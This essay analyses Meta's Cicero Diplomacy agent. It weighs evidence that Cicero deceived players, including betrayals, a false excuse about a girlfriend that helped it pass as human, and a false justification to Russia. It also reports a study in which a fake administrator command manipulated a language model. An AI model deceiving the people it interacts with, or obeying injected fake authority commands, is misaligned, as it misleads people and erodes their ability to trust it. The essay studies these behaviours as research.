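Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues wrote that Cicero had reached human level while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He wrote that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", because its messages matched the actions it planned at the time, but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

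Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject this description. They define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or intentions of its own. They found four main examples in game transcripts and public comments by the team:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved there, and told Germany when England had been convinced.
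- Also as France, it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

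In the Reddit discussion eight months before this paper, Andrew Goff, a champion Diplomacy player on the team, wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. He said the researchers could see that Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them, and that it changed the plan later. His teammate Noam Brown added that Cicero might withhold details from a player it planned to attack. Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Brown as saying that "deception exists on a spectrum" and that the team was filtering out the most extreme forms.

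A player who promises to stay out of Burgundy while planning to enter it is lying. If the player makes the promise sincerely and then finds a better move, that is a change of plan, though the neighbour loses Burgundy either way. Cicero's design works against lying about its current plans but does little to prevent it from changing them later. Cicero can abandon an agreement for a small expected gain, and it did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia could both be changes of plan, but it is impossible to tell from the transcripts without the intents behind each message.

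The North Sea case is harder for Meta to explain, because Cicero had made its plan with Germany before it reassured England. Park and colleagues call this premeditated. Cicero's design suggests another explanation, in which no part of the system was trying to deceive England. An intent is a list of orders, so it cannot represent a conditional promise, such as defending England if someone invades. The planner controls only the current turn, and the model that fills in later turns works from one conversation at a time, so Cicero can discuss different futures with different players. The value filter may make the problem worse, because it tends to discard messages that would put a victim on guard and keep those that leave the victim exposed.

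If this is right, Cicero could mislead England without ever sending a message that contradicted its plan for that turn. The writer Gwern made a similar point in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, arguing that honesty is a property of a whole system and that honest components can combine to produce deception. This supports Park and colleagues' broader conclusion, since their definition of deception does not require intent. It also means that although "largely honest" fairly describes how Cicero's messages relate to its immediate plans, it is a poor guide to whether an ally could rely on Cicero.

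The message about a girlfriend was false. Cicero's language model had learned from people who chat about their lives, and the team had blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to stop it from inventing such details. This message got through anyway, and it would have helped Cicero pass as human.

The team also had practical reasons to prefer honesty. Adam Lerer, another member, said they had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much future cooperation it would lose by lying. Goff reported that Cicero got clearly better results when it was honest and worked with allies over the long term. Park and colleagues do not estimate how often Cicero misled people. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that a later study found it less deceptive than human players.

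## Why negotiation was the harder step, and how far the evidence agrees

In 2019, Noam Brown and his colleagues looked for the hardest game they could find to work on next. Brown had helped build the first programs to beat top players at no-limit poker, and other researchers' agents had just beaten experts at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. In the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, he estimates that a team of five could have mastered the trading game Settlers of Catan in a year. An AI that negotiated with people in natural language still seemed like science fiction to him. He expected the project to take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, but it took about three years.

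Brown's explanation of the difficulty is easiest to see by contrast with poker. In two-player poker, a bot can play an equilibrium strategy and wait for its opponents to make mistakes. A Diplomacy player cannot do this, because progress usually depends on another player's units, and that player can choose to work with someone else. The argument has four parts:

- **People cooperate through shared conventions.** Brown says that humans will leave out a player who doesn't understand their norms and work with each other instead.
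- **Self-play need not find those conventions.** A bot that learned to negotiate without human data might do so in what Brown calls "gibberish robot language".
- **Every message has to fit the board, the earlier conversation and the agent's plan.** This part comes from the Cicero paper, which Brown wrote with the rest of the team.
- **Players must win trust although no promise binds them.** Brown calls trust the essence of the game, since players need allies but always have a reason to attack them.

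### Conventions with and without words

Brown applies the point about conventions to both forms of the game, and DORA's mismatch with human conventions in silent play supports this. Adding more players does not by itself cause such a mismatch, since self-play from scratch was enough to reach superhuman play in six-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest in the Cicero paper that it worked there because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. Because Diplomacy agents needed human conventions even in silent play, that need alone cannot explain why negotiation was harder.

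Language makes the problem much worse. The rules give every order a fixed effect, so a support from DORA strengthens a French attack on Burgundy whatever habit produced it. Some of DORA's habits will also match human ones because they are good moves. But the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary. Two copies of a program could assign 75 invented words to the 75 provinces in 75!, or about 10¹⁰⁹, different ways. All would work equally well, and nothing in self-play favours the English names. DORA still scored close to an equal share among people, but human players could not have understood messages from a negotiator that used a private language.

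For an agent that learns only from self-play, negotiating is a different kind of problem from choosing orders. For Meta's agents the difference was closer to one of degree, because human data supplied the conventions for both orders and messages. But the team could use self-play to improve on human orders, as it did with Diplodocus, which started from human play. It could not improve on human messages in the same way. Cicero's self-play left out conversations, so its language model learned only to imitate people.

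Brown says that fairly weak players produced most of the data Cicero learned to imitate, and that imitation alone does not yield expert play even in chess or Go. The team asked the language model to write like someone in roughly the top fifth of players by rating, but no stage of its training rewarded a message for helping to win a game. Cicero's team did not solve the problem of how to learn negotiation through self-play, but worked around it.

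### The cost of a bad message

Cicero exchanged an average of 292 messages per game and wrote about 128 of them. At that volume, even a low error rate becomes a problem. If each message it wrote had an independent 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in a game would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%.

A mistake in a message can also lead to others. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a player may ask the agent to explain an error, which gives it a harder message to write, or may choose a different ally. The language model also imitates its own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes the next more likely. Silent play has no real equivalent, because a program can always check whether an order is legal, even if the order is a bad idea.

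Players forgave more than the team had feared. Brown expected them to identify the bot within about five games and would have considered ten lucky, but Cicero played all 40 without being identified. He credits the quality of the language model, but also thinks that people who receive an odd message assume the sender is distracted or drunk long before they suspect a bot. The team believes that five-minute turns also helped. The league was therefore a fairly lenient test of whether Cicero could keep its messages consistent.

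In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues gave players ten minutes per turn and told them beforehand that they would face a bot. The players guessed which opponents were human. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. Even people facing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The longer turns may have exposed more of Cicero's mistakes, but the warning alone would have made people look for them.

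### Did talking win Cicero's games?

Negotiation could have been hard to build and still have added little to Cicero's score. The best test would be to enter a silent Cicero in the same league, but Meta's team tested silent versions only in simulated games. Bakhtin and colleagues ran 280 games for each pairing, with one agent playing against six copies of another. The imitation agents in these games copied both the orders and the messages of human players.

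| Lone agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | Not tested |
| Cicero, sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Against the imitation agents, Cicero scored less than half as much when it sent no messages. Its score tracked the number of messages it sent almost perfectly, and their content made no visible difference. Cicero did slightly better without its intents or its nonsense filters, because it could then send more messages. The imitation agents took frequent friendly messages as a sign of friendly behaviour, the same weakness that Russia's false thanks exploited. When the other six players were Ciceros, sending more messages had little effect, although an agent that neither sent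 messages nor took account of those it received still scored almost four points lower.

The league games provide some evidence about real people. The researchers compared the orders Cicero finally gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written to it. They also worked out what Diplodocus would have done in the same positions. They then counted supports between Cicero and other players that matched the move actually played, and supports that decided an outcome:

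| Orders | Matched support moves per game | Decisive supports per game |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Cicero before that turn's messages | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Cicero after negotiating | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Human players | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Talking to people helped Cicero coordinate with them, though not as well as they coordinated with each other. The table probably overstates the effect, because the other players chose their orders after talking to Cicero and had no chance to adapt to the alternatives. It also doesn't show how many points the extra coordination was worth.

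Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that negotiation did little to improve Cicero's results. They ran 180 games among seven Ciceros, only three of which could send messages. These three used ordinary language in a third of the games, sent only messages about game actions in another third, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest. Neither ordinary language nor messages about game actions produced a significantly different number of supply centres from random messages. Messages about game actions did better of the two, but gained only 0.2 centres over random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

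This shows that Cicero's tactics matter more than its messages when the listener is another Cicero, which was designed to discount messages that conflict with the sender's interests. Human listeners may respond differently. The interval is also consistent with a useful effect, since 0.9 centres is almost a fifth of the average player's share of the 34.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four humans, with Cicero agents in the other seats, and typically ended after 14 movement turns. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games.

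That result is less one-sided than it looks, because Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, with about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Cicero was very probably stronger than these opponents, but Wongkamjan and colleagues go too far in saying that the result "strongly suggests" superhuman strategy. Copies of one program at the same table can predict each other unusually well, and not all the human players were experts.

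The wins also don't show how much of Cicero's success came from tactics and how much from conversation, because every Cicero in these games used both. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten more games in which Cicero could send human players only messages about game actions. A large drop in its win rate would show that its other messages had been helping.

### Persuasion and trust

In the same 24 games, the researchers measured negotiation more directly, by checking whether messages changed what players did. Before each round of messages, the human players entered their planned orders. The researchers took Cicero's plans from its intents. If Germany plans to move to the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

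To find these cases among 27,665 messages, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. The training examples came from 8,878 hand-annotated utterances in earlier human games. About half of these utterances, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no game action. In a check against expert judgements, 81% of the cases the method flagged as persuasion were correct, and it found 72% of the real ones. For broken commitments, only 51% of the flagged cases were correct.

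Humans and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, with different results:

| Who made the suggestion | Who received it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People followed Cicero's suggestions about half as often as they followed each other's. Its suggestions may have been less convincing, but the players also knew they were facing a bot and could usually tell which players it controlled. In a survey after the games, which received 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, and 29% agreed.

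The players also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. Yet the researchers' method flagged broken commitments in only 0.8% of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5% of messages between humans. These rates are based on 53 and 35 flagged messages, and around half of the flags are probably wrong, so they don't establish that Cicero was more reliable. They do suggest that players distrusted Cicero more than its conduct warranted. The human players were poor judges of honesty, and correctly identified only five lies from each other.

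Human players were also more willing to lie to Cicero than to each other. By their own account, they told it 273 deliberate lies and told each other 45. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages that humans sent. But humans wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, so lies made up about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

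That belief had some basis, because Cicero planned its dialogue around the current turn and did not model relationships. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero's intents gave the planner little control over when it asked a question, explained a decision or revealed information for strategic reasons. Cicero could still send such messages, but it was imitating people who had reasons for sending them.

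Imitation could still produce a convincing promise. Brown recalls a player who was nervous about Cicero's units near the border. Cicero was planning to move the other way, and it sent a sympathetic message promising not to attack. Brown found this "kind of scary" because it seemed so human. The reassurance was true for that turn, but Cicero could not estimate how keeping or breaking its promise would help or hurt it five turns later.

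Cicero scored highly in games with people without a method for building trust over time, which weakens the argument that trust made the game so hard. Perhaps imitating friendly players is enough in two-hour games, or perhaps such short games give players little chance to benefit from a reputation. Longer negotiations would help distinguish these possibilities, and Bakhtin and colleagues recommend them as a harder test.

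### Why 27% and 25.8% are not comparable

Diplodocus-High averaged 27% in the silent tournament, and Cicero averaged 25.8% in the negotiated league. These scores are not directly comparable, because each is a share of the points won against a particular group of people, so their similarity does not show that Meta's agents played both forms of the game equally well. Players in the silent tournament knew that every game included a bot, and some of them tried to find it and attack it. Cicero's opponents did not know, and they could negotiate with each other as well as with Cicero. The 1.2-point gap is also smaller than the standard error of four points on the Diplodocus score.

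A fair comparison would have the same people play both forms with the same information about the bot. Even then, equal scores would not mean that the two agents had been equally hard to build. Negotiation could have been harder to add even if tactics won most of the points. The history supports Brown on the question of difficulty. SearchBot reached human-level no-press play in 2020. Cicero came two years later and needed a similar kind of planner, plus systems for writing and checking messages.

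### Starting from language instead

Meta's team had to add language to a strong planner, whereas general-purpose language models start with language and need to plan well. Duffy and colleagues built a harness that describes the board in text, lists the legal orders and lets each model write to one player or to everyone. In their main test, a model played France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of messages, and games ended by 1925 at the latest. A model's score was the year it reached plus its supply centres, with a bonus for winning early.

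Larger models generally scored higher, but even models with 24 billion parameters could finish a game without training on Diplomacy. Their orders were often poor, though. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of them, and smaller models tended to leave their units in place. With instructions that strongly encouraged attacks, Mistral-Small reduced its share of hold orders from 58.9% to 24.1%. Similar instructions raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine. These instructions were about how to use units, so much of the models' weakness seems to have been tactical.

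Duffy and colleagues also compared two of the strongest models, o3 and Kimi-K2, with and without messages. In silent games, o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). With messages, it led by only 0.65 (p = 0.79). They had suspected that good relations might hold o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. The data are too noisy to confirm this. Judging by the reported p-values, the drop in o3's lead, about 2.5 points, is smaller than its standard error.

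Persuasion among models can also work very differently from persuasion among people. In another experiment, Turkey began as the enemy of every other power, all controlled by Mistral-Small, and had one round of negotiations to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked better on the model than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator command ordering the recipient to reply "Yes, my liege" succeeded about as often as the best ordinary approach and improved relations by more than twice as much.

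A person would probably laugh at that command, so success against Mistral-Small is weak evidence that a model could win over a human ally. None of these games included human players. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may give much better orders. But the models in these tests could converse easily and needed the most help with their moves.
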